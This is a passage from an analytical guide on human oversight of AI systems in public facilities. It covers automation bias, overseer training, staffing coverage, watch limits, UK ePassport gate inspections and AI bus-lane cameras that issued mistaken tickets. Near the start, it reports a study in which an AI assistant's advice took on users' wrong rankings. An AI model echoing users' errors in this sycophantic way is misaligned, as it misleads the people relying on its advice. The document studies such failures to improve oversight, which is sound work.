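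Staff who consult a chatbot can also mislead it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People's mistakes spread into the assistant's advice and made it worse. Training in prompt writing reduced direct copying of wrong rankings but didn't stop errors from spreading. A nurse using a triage tool with a chat function should therefore enter the patient's symptoms before mentioning any suspected diagnosis.

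### Warnings, cues and habits

Some simple measures seem to add to what a course achieves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified tissue images for an invented disease, with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. Participants were less inclined to follow its wrong suggestions when the researchers stressed how often it was wrong rather than how often it was right. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped.

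Skitka's "Verify" reminders had no effect on students who were busy with other tasks. The tissue task, where a warning did help, showed one image at a time, so warnings may mainly help people who have attention to spare. Even then, in the third experiment, people who got the warning along with the AI's help made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Instructors should say that a detector "is wrong one time in five" instead of "is 80% accurate", which takes only a few seconds, but a safety plan should give this very little credit.

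On-screen cues have done better among physicians who already had AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 of them worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half also saw the chatbot's general accuracy, plus a score and a traffic light for each case, calculated from the ratings of three language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small, and a cue like this fails whenever the models that produce it make the same error as the chatbot.

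Operators can also train triage nurses to judge each patient before they see the tool's ranking. The evidence for this habit has so far been indirect, but *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested it directly in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers and found that it helped. The teachers responded to written scenarios, so the result is weak evidence that a nurse would keep up the habit when the waiting room is full.

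### What airport screening offers a small facility

Airport baggage screening has a more developed training system than most settings in this field. In the EU, screeners who read X-ray images must keep training after they qualify and renew their certification. Many airports also use threat image projection, in which software inserts an artificial weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the threat was artificial. The software records whether the screener caught it.

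Adding artificial pictures lets managers measure performance even when real events are rare. The invented review centre sees one real gun among 3,650 alerts a year, so adding one artificial gun picture a week would give managers 52 more results a year.

It would do less to stop reviewers missing rare targets. Pictures with guns would rise from 0.03% to about 1.4% of the total, which is still close to the frequency at which Wolfe's volunteers missed so many targets. To reach 10%, the centre would need about 400 artificial pictures a year, or nearly eight a week. Even then the benefit is doubtful, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding images with known targets didn't improve sensitivity. For a small operator, inserted images are more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

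Inserting images into a live feed also carries a risk that airport X-ray machines mostly avoid. A screenshot of an artificial gun could reach a principal or a police officer, just as the cancelled picture did at Kenwood. The software would have to keep the picture on the reviewer's screen and reveal that it was a test before anyone could forward it. Usually only the supplier can build this, so an operator should ask for it when negotiating the contract.

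An offline test takes much less work and carries no such risk. Reviewing 20 recorded pictures at 15 seconds each takes five minutes, so testing 12 reviewers four times a year would take four hours of staff time, plus perhaps a day or two for someone to collect and label the pictures. The operator would need new pictures for each test, because staff will remember the ones they have seen.

A small facility can also copy the expiry date. If authority to cancel alerts lapses after a set period unless the person passes the test again, nobody has to decide whether a respected colleague needs retesting. But a person who fails can't fill the post until they pass, so the operator needs someone else who can.

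### Losing the skill to work without the system

Overseers who rarely do the job by hand may become worse at it, yet they need that skill when the automated system fails. The EU briefing gives the example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots had to fly manually at high altitude, failed to recognise a stall, and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. They were experienced, but mostly with planes that were working normally, and investigators found that they lacked adequate training for handling such a situation without automation.

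*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes one way that people can lose skill. They treat the automated output as a replacement for their own search and analysis, when it should be one input among several. A border officer who waits for the gate to flag problems no longer practises finding them.

Staff may also keep making a system's mistakes after they stop using it. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI went on making its errors after the help stopped, even though they could do the task well without it. If a triage tool regularly ranks one group of patients too low, the nurses who take over when it fails might do the same. A fallback drill should therefore test whether the nurses' decisions are right, as well as whether the queue keeps moving.

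Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* breaks down by experience the results of the 27 radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. New staff hired straight into oversight may never do enough unaided work to acquire the judgement the post requires. New border officers could spend time checking passports at a desk before they watch the gates, and then return to the desk regularly.

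### How often to practise

The experiments above don't show how often staff need refresher training. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested their students in the same session, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing. To choose an interval, an operator can start with how often staff practise each skill on the job. A school guard who opens 50 bags a day doesn't need a monthly drill in opening bags, but may go years without stopping the scanner or finding a knife.

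A facility can also measure how quickly its own staff forget their training. It could give unannounced tests to a third of them one month after training, another third after three months and the rest after six. If nearly everyone passes at three months and many fail at six, practice every three months is reasonable. With 12 staff, each group would have only four people, and one person's bad day could distort the result, so sites with the same system would do better to combine their figures. Until an operator has such results, it could follow the twice-yearly schedule that Maryland's inspector general recommended for Baltimore County's executives and police.

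Some changes to a system should prompt training even when none is scheduled. A new software version, a moved camera or a different alert threshold can make last month's list of known failures wrong. A short briefing at the start of a shift may be enough if staff learn what now goes wrong and try any control that has changed.

### Supervisors, temporary staff and outside responders

Gaube and colleagues include among oversight personnel people trained to take over control, people who evaluate single outputs, and people who understand technical failures. These groups don't all need the same course. The EU briefing recommends fitting training to people's expertise and experience.

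Supervisors who cover breaks need all six abilities. They also have to decide when to stop the system, call in extra staff and approve a restart, and they should practise making those decisions with incomplete information. Managers need to learn how to respond to a colleague's mistaken override, because one public reprimand can undo much of the teaching. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people overseeing an AI grader wanted their responsibilities explained clearly and a chance to exchange views with other overseers. A supervisor can provide both in a ten-minute meeting about last week's alerts.

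Temporary staff, such as seasonal officers at border gates, often start when the facility is busiest and have the least time to learn. Before the first shift they need to know how to raise an alarm, whom to call, what the system misses and what to do if it stops. Teaching this might take half an hour, but it is not enough preparation for an oversight post. They should work elsewhere, or alongside a trained overseer, until they pass the same test as everyone else.

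Police officers, paramedics and dispatchers need to know what an alert means, whether a person has confirmed it and how to find out if someone has cancelled it, but they don't need to operate the system. In a joint drill, the facility could send the dispatcher a marked test alert, cancel it two minutes later, and then have a member of staff report the original picture by phone. If the dispatcher can't discover the cancellation, the drill has revealed a fault without an armed response. Police shifts and staff change, so a single drill with the officers on duty that day leaves most of the force untrained.

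### Does training shift the blame?

Training can become a way to blame staff for a badly designed system. Once an employee has signed a form confirming they know about automation bias, their employer can treat the next missed alert as a personal failure. The EU briefing compares this with aviation, where the label "pilot error" can hide poor procedures, confusing displays and pressure from the organisation. It also gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a tool that recommended cancer treatments. The suppliers relied on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

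The objection is right about training that only requires a signature. It is weaker against training that includes tests, because the results can show where the fault is. If one of 12 overseers misses a cancelled alert in a drill, that person probably needs more practice, but if nine miss it, the display is at fault and the operator should change it. At Kenwood, a course could have taught administrators to check for a cancellation, but they would have had to remember to do so while they thought a student had a gun, which a clearer display would not have required.

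Leaving staff untrained wouldn't protect them from blame either, since they would still be closest to the accident and even less able to prevent it. But the reply to the objection holds only if somebody acts on the drill results. If nine people fail a drill and the operator just sends them all on another course, it has done what the objection predicts. Each drill record should therefore list how the equipment and the procedure contributed to a failure and name the manager who has to fix them. Staff should be able to see whether that manager did.

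## Trained people on every shift

An operator can train its staff well and still leave an AI system running with no trained person overseeing it. An oversight post is a position that must have a trained overseer while the system is in use. Coverage is the share of operating time in which every oversight post has a trained person in it.

Headcount is a poor measure of coverage because it includes untrained staff and people on holiday. The percentage of staff who are trained is also a poor measure because it doesn't show when they work. If 90% of a hospital's triage nurses have passed the test but only the other 10% work nights, the hospital has no trained triage nurse on duty at night.

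### From trained staff to covered shifts

If 60% of a facility's staff are trained and a manager picks three people at random for each of 14 weekly shifts, the chance that all three people on a shift are untrained is 0.4 cubed, or 6.4%. On average, about 0.9 shifts a week would have nobody trained.

If the facility has two oversight posts, a shift also falls short when only one of the three people is trained, which happens 28.8% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4). In total, 35% of shifts fall short, or about 4.9 a week. The average of 1.8 trained people per shift is close to two, but it doesn't show how often shifts fall short.

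These figures assume a large staff. In a team of ten with six trained people, the chance that a shift has no trained staff drops to 3.3%, but one shift in three still has fewer than two trained people.

A manager can improve coverage a lot by deliberately spreading trained staff across shifts. Trained people fill about 25 of the rota's 42 weekly places, enough to put one on every shift and a second on 11 shifts. That leaves three shifts without a second trained person, instead of about five. Putting two on every shift would take 28 places, or two thirds of the rota. A facility with one post can therefore fix its coverage by rewriting the rota, but a facility with two posts also has to train more people or give its trained staff more shifts.

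Real rotas can also spread trained staff less evenly than random assignment would. If senior staff have the training and also choose their shifts first, untrained staff will end up concentrated on evenings and weekends.

Breaks cause gaps that a list of shifts doesn't show. If the only trained person on a seven-hour shift takes an hour of breaks and an untrained colleague stands in, coverage for that shift is 86%.

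### How many people one post needs

Keeping one post filled takes several trained people. This example uses the same 14 weekly shifts of seven hours each and assumes that a full-time employee works five of them. The other allowances below are also assumptions, and an operator should replace them with figures from its own records.

| Allowance, added step by step | Trained people needed for one post |
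|---|---|
| No absences and no breaks | 2.8 |
| Each person is away nine weeks a year for leave, sickness and courses | 3.4 |
| Each person takes an hour of breaks per shift | 4.0 |
| Each person spends only half of the remaining time watching | 7.9 |

The last row shows the effect of a watch limit, the longest time one person may monitor without a break or a change of task. The limit doubles the number of trained people needed but not the wage bill, because they spend half their time on other useful work. An operator that trains only four people for a post and then adopts a strict watch limit will violate either the limit or the rule that only trained people may watch.

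### Three jobs at the border gates

Two inspections of the UK's ePassport gates show how coverage fails in practice. Border Force, the part of the Home Office that runs passport control, gives its officers three jobs at the gates:

- The monitoring officer watches live footage of up to ten gates, checks that people enter one at a time, responds to watchlist matches and logs faults. Until 2017 the limit was five gates.
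- The referrals officer questions travellers whom the gates have rejected, any of whom might be an impostor.
- The roving officer watches the queue for trafficked children and other vulnerable people, because travellers who use the gates don't normally speak to an officer.

Border Force's procedures forbid staff to open the gates without a monitoring officer and a referrals officer, where local arrangements require both. Halls with more than five gates must also have a roving officer. The guidance recommends at least two roving officers for halls with more than ten gates.

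The only requirement the equipment enforces is that an authorised user must log in to the monitoring terminal before the gates will work. A login does not show that the user is still looking at the screen.

### The first inspection and its recommendations

*An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) relied mostly on video interviews with staff at five airports, because the pandemic kept inspectors out of the arrival halls. Monitoring officers told the inspectors that they rarely kept to the time limits of 30 minutes (recommended) and one hour (maximum). One had worked for up to three hours. Another said that three or four hours was fine and that they still felt effective, though this is weak evidence that they were. Others found it hard to concentrate after two hours.

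New monitoring officers learned the job from a colleague in about an hour. Those colleagues had received their training several years earlier, when the gates were installed, and no refresher since.

Four of Neal's 15 recommendations concerned the people in these posts. He wanted all public-facing staff to take a course on protecting vulnerable people, and all roving officers to take a classroom course in behavioural detection. He also wanted monitoring officers to stop after an hour, and airports with more than ten gates in operation to have enough staff for two roving officers.

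The Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) accepted the one-hour limit and partly accepted the two training recommendations. It rejected only one of the 15 recommendations, the one on roving officers. The guidance would still advise two roving officers, but deployment would "always be subject to tactical assessments by managers on the ground".

### Three airports in May 2023

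In May 2023, the inspectors returned to watch the gates in operation. They visited Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted.

| | Heathrow Terminal 4 | Luton | Stansted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roving officers on duty | One | One | One, with 30 gates open |
| Time spent monitoring | Regularly over an hour, according to officers | Almost two hours, according to one officer | 1 hour 45 minutes observed; 90 minutes rostered on average |
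| Rota for the gate posts | No details given | Often blank or incomplete | None; the duty manager assigned people |
| Radios | None for any of the three jobs | Monitoring and roving officers had them; accounts of the referrals officers conflict | One shared by three monitoring officers; none for referrals officers |

Neal concluded that none of the three airports followed the guidance on roving officers. This is clear for Stansted and for Luton, which has 15 gates, but less certain for Heathrow Terminal 4. That terminal had ten gates in February 2021, and the guidance Neal quotes applies to halls with more than ten, although his recommendation refers to "ten or more". If the terminal still had ten in 2023, one roving officer was enough under the guidance as written.

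At Stansted, the shortage came partly from a safety rule. A local risk assessment required roving officers to have a higher level of personal safety training because the area around the gates could become crowded, and sometimes nobody on duty had that training. The airport also had fewer staff than planned. Managers confirmed that the gates sometimes ran with no roving officer. They had recorded the problem on their risk register for three months in a row and reminded operational managers that the post must always be filled, though reminders could not make up for the shortage of trained officers.

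On 1 May, Luton introduced a policy that a roving officer must be present whenever the gates are open. When inspectors visited two days later, the paper roster was routinely blank, or had one officer's name in the first row and an arrow down the page. A manager reading it later couldn't tell whether that officer had worked all day without relief or nobody had recorded the changes. The inspectors saw no manager checking the roster.

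Some people in the posts lacked the training for them. A roving officer at Heathrow had received no behavioural detection training and only limited safeguarding training. The officer spoke to no passengers during the 20 minutes that inspectors watched. When asked about unaccompanied children, the officer thought the monitoring officer would pick them up. At Heathrow and Luton, more than half of the roving officers inspectors observed were seasonal staff. All of these posts would appear filled on the rota, but only trained people count towards coverage.

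Even trained officers were often busy with something else. Roving officers at Luton opened and closed queue barriers for airline crew and explained to passengers how the gates worked, which airport staff were supposed to do. This was helpful, but the officers weren't watching the rest of the queue while they did it.

Officers also left their posts because they had no radios. At Stansted, referrals officers who had a question left their desks and knocked on the window of the duty manager's room, sometimes without securing the barrier behind them. At Heathrow, a referrals officer had to leave the desk to deal with an alert about a passenger. A monitoring officer called the duty manager's room on a mobile phone, and a manager arrived eight minutes later and asked whether somebody had called. Neal's report is inconsistent about how often these desks were empty. It describes a referrals officer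 as always in post at all three airports, but also describes desks at Heathrow as unmanned for a significant period.

Monitoring officers can sometimes be right to leave their posts. When a gate's exit doors stuck open at Stansted, an officer left the screen, against the guidance, and stopped the passenger. The officer then checked with another monitoring officer that the gate had properly cleared the last person to leave. Stansted had three monitoring officers on duty, so leaving the screen briefly was less risky than it would have been for an officer working alone.

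### A recommendation closed on paper

The Home Office had accepted the one-hour limit in January 2022. In an update from May 2023, the month of the visits, it considered the recommendation closed, saying that it had reissued the instructions to operational managers and that its internal checks would monitor compliance.

The Home Office sent out the instructions again. It then closed the recommendation on the basis of future monitoring, before that monitoring had shown that officers were taking shorter turns. Inspectors found that officers at all three airports routinely took turns of more than an hour, and Neal asked the Home Office to reopen the recommendation.

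Luton Airport's old deployment lists showed that officers often spent more than an hour in these monitoring posts. Anyone who had compared a few weeks of lists with the one-hour limit would have found the problem without visiting the arrivals hall. The Home Office could have kept the recommendation open until, for example, 95% of monitoring turns in a three-month sample ended within the hour.

Luton's officers also explained that the instructions didn't work because the airport was so busy that managers often diverted the officer who was due to take over. A monitoring officer whose relief doesn't arrive has to exceed the limit or leave the gates unwatched, regardless of the instructions. Neal advised managers to roster enough people to cover breaks and to replace a relief officer who is called away.

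### What the Home Office promised, and later findings

The Home Office (2024) fully accepted five of the six recommendations from the second inspection, including the one for two or more roving officers, which it had rejected two years earlier. It said local managers at the three airports would address the one-hour limit and the number of roving officers by 31 March 2024, "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery". That condition leaves much of the old discretion in place, since keeping the queue moving was the reason for many of the breaches.

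The Home Office partly accepted the recommendation to give every officer at the gates a radio, and promised a review to decide how to issue radios at each site. It said it had already implemented the recommendation on supervising roving officers, citing an existing check in which managers confirm that trained roving officers are in place. Neal's inspectors had seen no checks on whether deployments were effective overall.

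A later inspection suggests that Border Force still found it hard to know who was trained. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, reported that Border Force was still building a national training record. Without one, ports can keep their own lists, but headquarters can't easily compare training with rotas across the country. Tuckett examined how officers refuse people entry, not how they staff the gates, so his findings don't show whether the 2024 promises were kept.

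The UK government planned to let accompanied children aged 8 and 9 use the eGates from 8 July 2026 if they are at least 120 cm tall, according to *More children eligible for eGates in boost for families this summer* (2026). It estimated that this would make 1.5 million more children eligible over a year. Border Force created the roving job in 2015 because of concerns about children using the gates, so leaving that job unstaffed would be more serious after the change.

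### How far the inspections can be trusted

The second inspection covered three sites, with one day of observation at each. Neal suspected that every UK port ignored the guidance on roving officers, but he didn't test this. Officers reported the longest monitoring times, which were three or four hours in the first inspection and almost two hours at Luton. The inspectors themselves observed 1 hour 45 minutes at Stansted, which is stronger evidence.

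The airports knew the inspectors were coming, and Stansted's visit had been moved by a week because of evacuation flights from Sudan. Managers had good reason to staff the gates well for the inspections, so staffing may have been worse on ordinary days.

More seriously, neither inspection measured what officers missed because of these gaps. Nobody knows how many trafficked children or impostors passed through while a post was empty or an officer was tired. Border Force's records couldn't show the number, because they didn't separate vulnerable people found at the gates from those found at ordinary desks.

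There is some evidence that filling the roving post well helps. In 2023, inspectors saw a roving officer find missing pages in the passport of a traveller who was eligible to use the gates. In September 2019, Home Office analysts compared a dedicated, specially trained roving team at Heathrow Terminal 2 with other officers there. According to Neal, they concluded only that the extra training, and more roving officers in halls with over ten gates, "may" help.

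### How long one person should watch

People notice less as a watch goes on, so an operator needs a limit, but official rules for similar screen work differ.

| Rule | Longest watch | Afterwards | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU baggage screening | Normally 20 minutes | At least 10 minutes without reviewing images | Images don't arrive in an uninterrupted flow |
| Frontex, automated border gates | 30 minutes | A change of task, as an option | Natural pauses or moderate traffic |
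| UK Border Force, ePassport gates | 30 minutes recommended | No set break | Operational reasons, up to one hour |

The baggage limit comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in February 2016. Border Force's limit broadly follows the 30 minutes that Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommended in *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015).

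The length of the break matters as much as the limit on watching time, because both affect how many staff are needed. Under the baggage rule, each person can watch for two thirds of the time, so three people can cover two screens. If overseers watch for 30 minutes and then do something else for 30, two screens need four people. A limit with no minimum break can have little effect, because an officer could look away for a minute and then start another half-hour.

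Border Force's rota also conflicts with its own 30-minute recommendation for monitoring. Officers rotate through duties called "fixed points", which usually last an hour. An officer who monitors for one normal fixed point works twice the recommended time, even if relief arrives on schedule. To meet the recommendation, managers would have to halve the slots or have two officers share each one.

Other facilities should be careful about copying the exceptions for quiet periods. A border officer has nobody to watch when no flight has landed, but a lifeguard with only four swimmers still has to watch all of them, because any of them could get into trouble.

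A 20-minute limit would make little difference for a gun-alert reviewer who gets only ten pictures a day. The operator should worry more about whether the reviewer is always reachable, including during lunch. A second trained reviewer who takes over the alerts at a fixed time would solve that problem.

### A minimum that nobody can trade away

Some safety fields set a minimum staffing level that managers can't lower to save time. US nuclear regulations require a licensed senior operator in the control room and another licensed operator at the controls at all times while a reactor is running. Because the rule specifies where these people must be, as well as their number and qualifications, having licensed staff elsewhere in the plant doesn't satisfy it.

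Most public facilities don't need rules that strict, but they can write theirs in the same form. A rule such as "adequate trained staff will be available" is too vague to check during a given shift. An airport could instead specify that no more than ten gates may open unless two trained roving officers are in the hall. A hospital could require a nurse who has passed the test within the past six months to be at the triage desk whenever the tool is on.

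The rule should also treat a post as unstaffed when an untrained stand-in fills it. Otherwise, managers under pressure will use whoever is free, as Border Force did with seasonal staff.

### What to do when a post is empty

A post counts as empty when the overseer is ill, on a break without relief, doing another job or not trained. It will soon be empty when the overseer nears the watch limit. The operator has to decide beforehand how long a gap it can tolerate, which depends on how quickly harm can happen. An eight-minute gap may be acceptable at a desk where a traveller can wait, but not beside a pool.

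The shift lead should then take the first of four steps that works.

A trained reserve makes short-staffed shifts much less common. Suppose a shift has three posts, three trained people on the rota, and a 5% chance that any one of them is absent. All three turn up 86% of the time, so about two of the 14 weekly shifts are short. With a fourth trained person on the rota, only 1.4% of shifts are short, or about one every five weeks. The figure would be higher during a flu outbreak, when several people fall ill together. The reserve can do other work that they can drop immediately, which rules out tasks such as questioning a suspected smuggler.

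A facility without enough trained staff on a shift can reduce its service. If each officer may monitor only ten gates, an airport with 30 gates and two officers on duty can close ten. A school with no trained reviewer on duty could switch off automatic calls to the police and have staff check the scene first.

**Switching to the fallback** at a border means sending passengers to staffed desks. This can be worthwhile even when nothing has gone wrong. Officers at Glasgow told Neal's inspectors they had identified potential victims of modern slavery by closing the gates for certain "high risk" flights and examining every passenger.

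A pool can close when no trained person is on shift, because it can clear the water within minutes. Operators that can't close, such as an emergency department that can't send its patients home, need a larger reserve of trained staff and a fallback that their staff have practised.

Closing part of a service can also put pressure on whoever is responsible for the missing staff. Heathrow's owner withdrew its hosts, the airport employees who guide passengers to the gates, at the end of August 2020 to save money. Border Force then reported repeated problems. Some passengers entered the gates with babies, for example, though officers stopped them each time. Border Force warned the airport and, on 13 September, suspended the gates in Terminal 2. The airport then put four or five employees in the arrival halls, and the gates reopened on 15 September. Border Force reported no recurrence. However,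 passenger numbers were very low because of the pandemic, so two days without gates caused far less disruption than they would in a normal September.

### The case for local discretion

Managers can reasonably object that fixed rules ignore what is happening in the hall. A second roving officer may have little to do when one small flight arrives, and customs might urgently need that officer. Closing gates can also create a crowd, which is a safety risk.

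A strict rule could be very disruptive. With only one roving officer, Stansted would have had to close 20 of its 30 gates to stay within the guidance, on a day when the queue already stretched beyond its marked area. That would have moved most of the queue to the desks, which would have needed extra officers. Adding one more trained roving officer would be far less disruptive, but a duty manager can't train one that afternoon.

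Discretion works badly, however, when managers can see the effects of only one side of the choice. They see queues and hear passengers complain, but nobody sees the trafficked child whom an officer would have stopped if one had been on duty. Border Force staff told Tuckett that managers gave queues priority over examining doubtful passengers, and had pressed officers to admit people the officers wanted to question further. Senior management received reports when queues exceeded their time limits, while work on refusing entry attracted less attention.

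Inspectors at Stansted saw only one roving officer throughout their observation, even when 30 gates were open and the queue was overflowing. If managers had been matching staff to risk, they should have added a second officer then, so the staffing also doesn't look like careful judgement on their part. The managers themselves blamed a lack of trained people.

A workable compromise is to set a minimum number of officers and let managers decide how many to add. Managers could decide whether a busy hall needs three roving officers or four, but to go below two, a named manager would have to record the reason, the time and what they did instead, such as closing some gates or sending all children to a desk. The exception should expire after a set time, perhaps 30 minutes, so that the manager has to decide again.

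Border Force's watch limit had a similar structure. It recommended 30 minutes and allowed up to an hour for operational reasons, but it failed because officers could exceed the hour without anyone's approval. A timer on the monitoring terminal could alert the duty manager after 50 minutes, leaving ten minutes to find a replacement. If there was often nobody to send, senior managers would have to train more officers or open fewer gates.

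## Review intervals and recorded checks

After an operator writes its oversight plan, suppliers update the software, builders move cameras and trained staff leave, so the operator has to keep checking that the system works and that people still correct its mistakes. A recorded check is a test or review with its time, result and author written down so that someone else can verify it. The review interval is the time between two checks of the same thing.

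### Tickets that staff had reviewed

Transport agencies in New York and around Oakland, California, use cameras on buses to find vehicles that block bus lanes or bus stops. Both use software from Hayden AI. The software flags a vehicle, and a person then decides whether the owner gets a ticket. In 2024, drivers in both places received fines even though they had parked legally.

Bus cameras on two New York routes led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 went to vehicles in legal spots, because the software's settings left out the parking zones that interrupt one of the bus lanes. The rest, nearly 3,000, went to drivers during a warning period, when they should have received a notice without a fine.

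The city's transport department says a person reviews every violation its automated cameras record, including speeding and red-light offences. That is more than 40,000 a day. The department declined to say how many people do this work or how they missed the errors. At 30 seconds per violation, the reviews would take 48 people seven hours a day.

More time might have helped reviewers catch the tickets for legally parked cars, since the photo on at least one driver's ticket showed him in a legal zone. To catch the other errors, reviewers needed to know when fines started on that route, because a video of a car blocking a bus lane looks the same before and after that date. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026) quotes Marc Pfeiffer of Rutgers University, who thinks reviewers trained in AI's limits would be more likely to double-check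 its results. Such training might have spared some of the 870 drivers, but showing the start date on the reviewer's screen would have helped the rest more.

*Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025) cites a spokesman for New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), who said staff normally use the 60-day warning period to find and fix such glitches. But the system issued fines during that period, including mistaken ones. Hayden AI blamed the configuration and said the AI was not at fault. Even if that is right, an operator's checks have to cover the settings as well as the software's ability to recognise a car.

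George Han, a dermatologist, received more than ten of these tickets, three of them in one day. He had little success contesting them in court, and the letters of apology came only after a local television station reported his case.

AC Transit, the Oakland-area agency, says trained law enforcement staff review its cases. Alameda Post's *AC Transit AI Cameras Issue Tickets Mistakenly* reports that at one bus stop in Alameda, at least six parents from a nearby preschool received warnings or fines although they had parked legally, one of them nearly a block away. The agency didn't answer when the newspaper asked how many tickets were wrong, and it is unclear whether the software or the reviewers were at fault. When the article's writer went to contest her own ticket, the man at the counter wasn't surprised and said there were still bugs to work out. Counter staff who regularly hear such complaints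 may know about a fault before the people reviewing the videos do.

In both places, the errors appeared after the cameras had moved to new streets. New York was adding bus routes, and AC Transit had evaluated its cameras on a single line before extending them to bus stops throughout its area in August 2024, according to its *Automated Camera Enforcement Expands Across Bus Lines, Warnings Start, August 7* (2024). Good results on one street are weak evidence that the cameras will be accurate on another with different parking rules.

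Los Angeles is extending the same kind of system to its DASH buses, with 60 days of warnings before fines begin on 2 January 2027. Mass Transit's *LADOT, city of Chicago advance automated bus lane enforcement* reports that city staff review every potential violation, as New York and AC Transit also promised. *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* (Silva, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles couple is already contesting a bus-lane ticket and says their dashcam video shows them turning into a garage. The city could use the warning period to check a sample of DASH notices against the parking rules on each street.

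### Four reviews and how often to do them

Having a person look at every case is part of daily oversight, but the operator can't tell from this how well that person does it. An operator needs four separate reviews, because a facility can pass any one of them and fail the others. The EU AI Act sets no intervals for these reviews, so the intervals below are proposals.

| Review | What the operator checks | Interval | Reason |
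|---|---|---|---|
| System test | A staged event produces an alert, the alert reaches the right people, and they can cancel it | A short test every shift, a full test every month | A fault can start at any time and stay hidden |
| Decision sample | Whether the system's outputs were right, and whether staff were right to accept or override them | Every week | One wrong setting can cause hundreds of errors, and the images may soon be gone |
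| Oversight check | Trained people filled the posts, and they notice and correct staged errors | Every month | A month covers nights, weekends and holidays |
| Continuation decision | Whether to keep, change or withdraw the system | Every year, and before renewing the contract | It needs results from every season |

New York's bus cameras might well have passed a system test, since they detected vehicles and sent in the evidence. But checking a sample of decisions would have quickly exposed the problem. Every fine on the two routes during the warning period was wrong, so a reviewer would have needed to compare only one ticket with the route's start date.

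The law can set an upper limit on the interval between samples. AC Transit must destroy images within 15 days if they don't show a violation. If it reviewed its rejected cases only once a month, about half of the images could already be gone.

Different people should do the four reviews. The shift lead can run the short test, but someone who doesn't work the shifts should choose and judge the sample. A manager from another site could do the oversight check. Someone with the power to cancel the contract, preferably not the person who signed it, should decide whether to keep using the system. The European Union briefing describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to rotate the people who supervise a system so that they don't grow too close to the supplier or the institution. The proposal also asks organisations to justify in writing their decision to use the system.

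A yearly decision should compare the system's benefits and errors with what would happen without it. The MTA says buses on routes with the cameras run 5% faster and are in 20% fewer collisions. Its cameras had issued more than 530,000 violations since 2019, so the 3,800 mistakes come to about 0.7% of the total. That rate includes only the errors that came to light, so somebody would have to check a sample of the other tickets to estimate the true rate.

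Before they see the year's results, managers should write down what would make them withdraw the system. Otherwise they can always find a reason to give it another year, especially if they have already cut the staff it was meant to assist.

### How the interval affects the risk

Some faults are obvious, such as an ePassport gate that won't open. Others stay hidden until someone tests the system or a real emergency happens. For example, a gun detector could stop sending alerts to the school office and nobody would notice, because a working detector rarely sends alerts either.

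Suppose such faults occur at random at a rate of *λ* per year, and the operator tests every *T* years. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or *T*/2. With *λ* faults a year, the share of time spent with a hidden fault is:

hidden share ≈ *λ* × *T* / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the same formula for industrial safety equipment. PFD is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the equipment doesn't work when someone needs it. If emergencies happen at random times, this chance equals the share of time the equipment has a hidden fault.

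With one hidden fault every two years, *λ* is 0.5:

| Test interval | Tests per year | Share of time with a hidden fault | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 12 | 2.1% | 7.6 days |
| Week | 52 | 0.48% | 1.8 days |
| Day | 365 | 0.07% | 6 hours |

Going from monthly to weekly tests takes 40 more tests a year and removes almost six days of hidden failure, or about three and a half hours per extra test. Going from weekly to daily takes another 313 tests, each of which removes only about seven minutes. A daily test is therefore worth doing only if it is very quick or runs automatically.

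One fault every two years is plausible even with good equipment, because a facility has many parts that can fail. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that, with yearly tests, would run for about 56 years on average before a test revealed a fault. A site with 25 such components can expect to find a fault about every two years.

The formula is accurate only when the interval between tests is short compared with the time between faults. With yearly tests it gives 25%, while the exact figure is 21%. The test must also reveal every fault, and staff must quickly repair what it finds. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the formula for safety equipment at industrial sites. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* adds that real emergencies should be much rarer than tests, since a test is meant to find a fault before an emergency exposes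 it. Weapons detectors in schools usually meet this condition.

Repair time can matter more than the interval between tests. If each repair takes five days and the facility keeps running as usual, it lacks a working system for an extra 0.7% of the time, which is more than the time lost to undetected faults under weekly testing. But staff know about the fault during repairs, so they can switch to the fallback until someone fixes it. Finding a fault is of little use if the shift lead writes "reported" on the form and opens the facility as normal.

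### Tests that leave something out

Many tests cover only part of the system. For example, a supplier can send a school an alert marked as a test every morning to check that the message arrives and that staff can cancel it, but this doesn't check whether the camera still points at the entrance or whether the software would recognise a gun.

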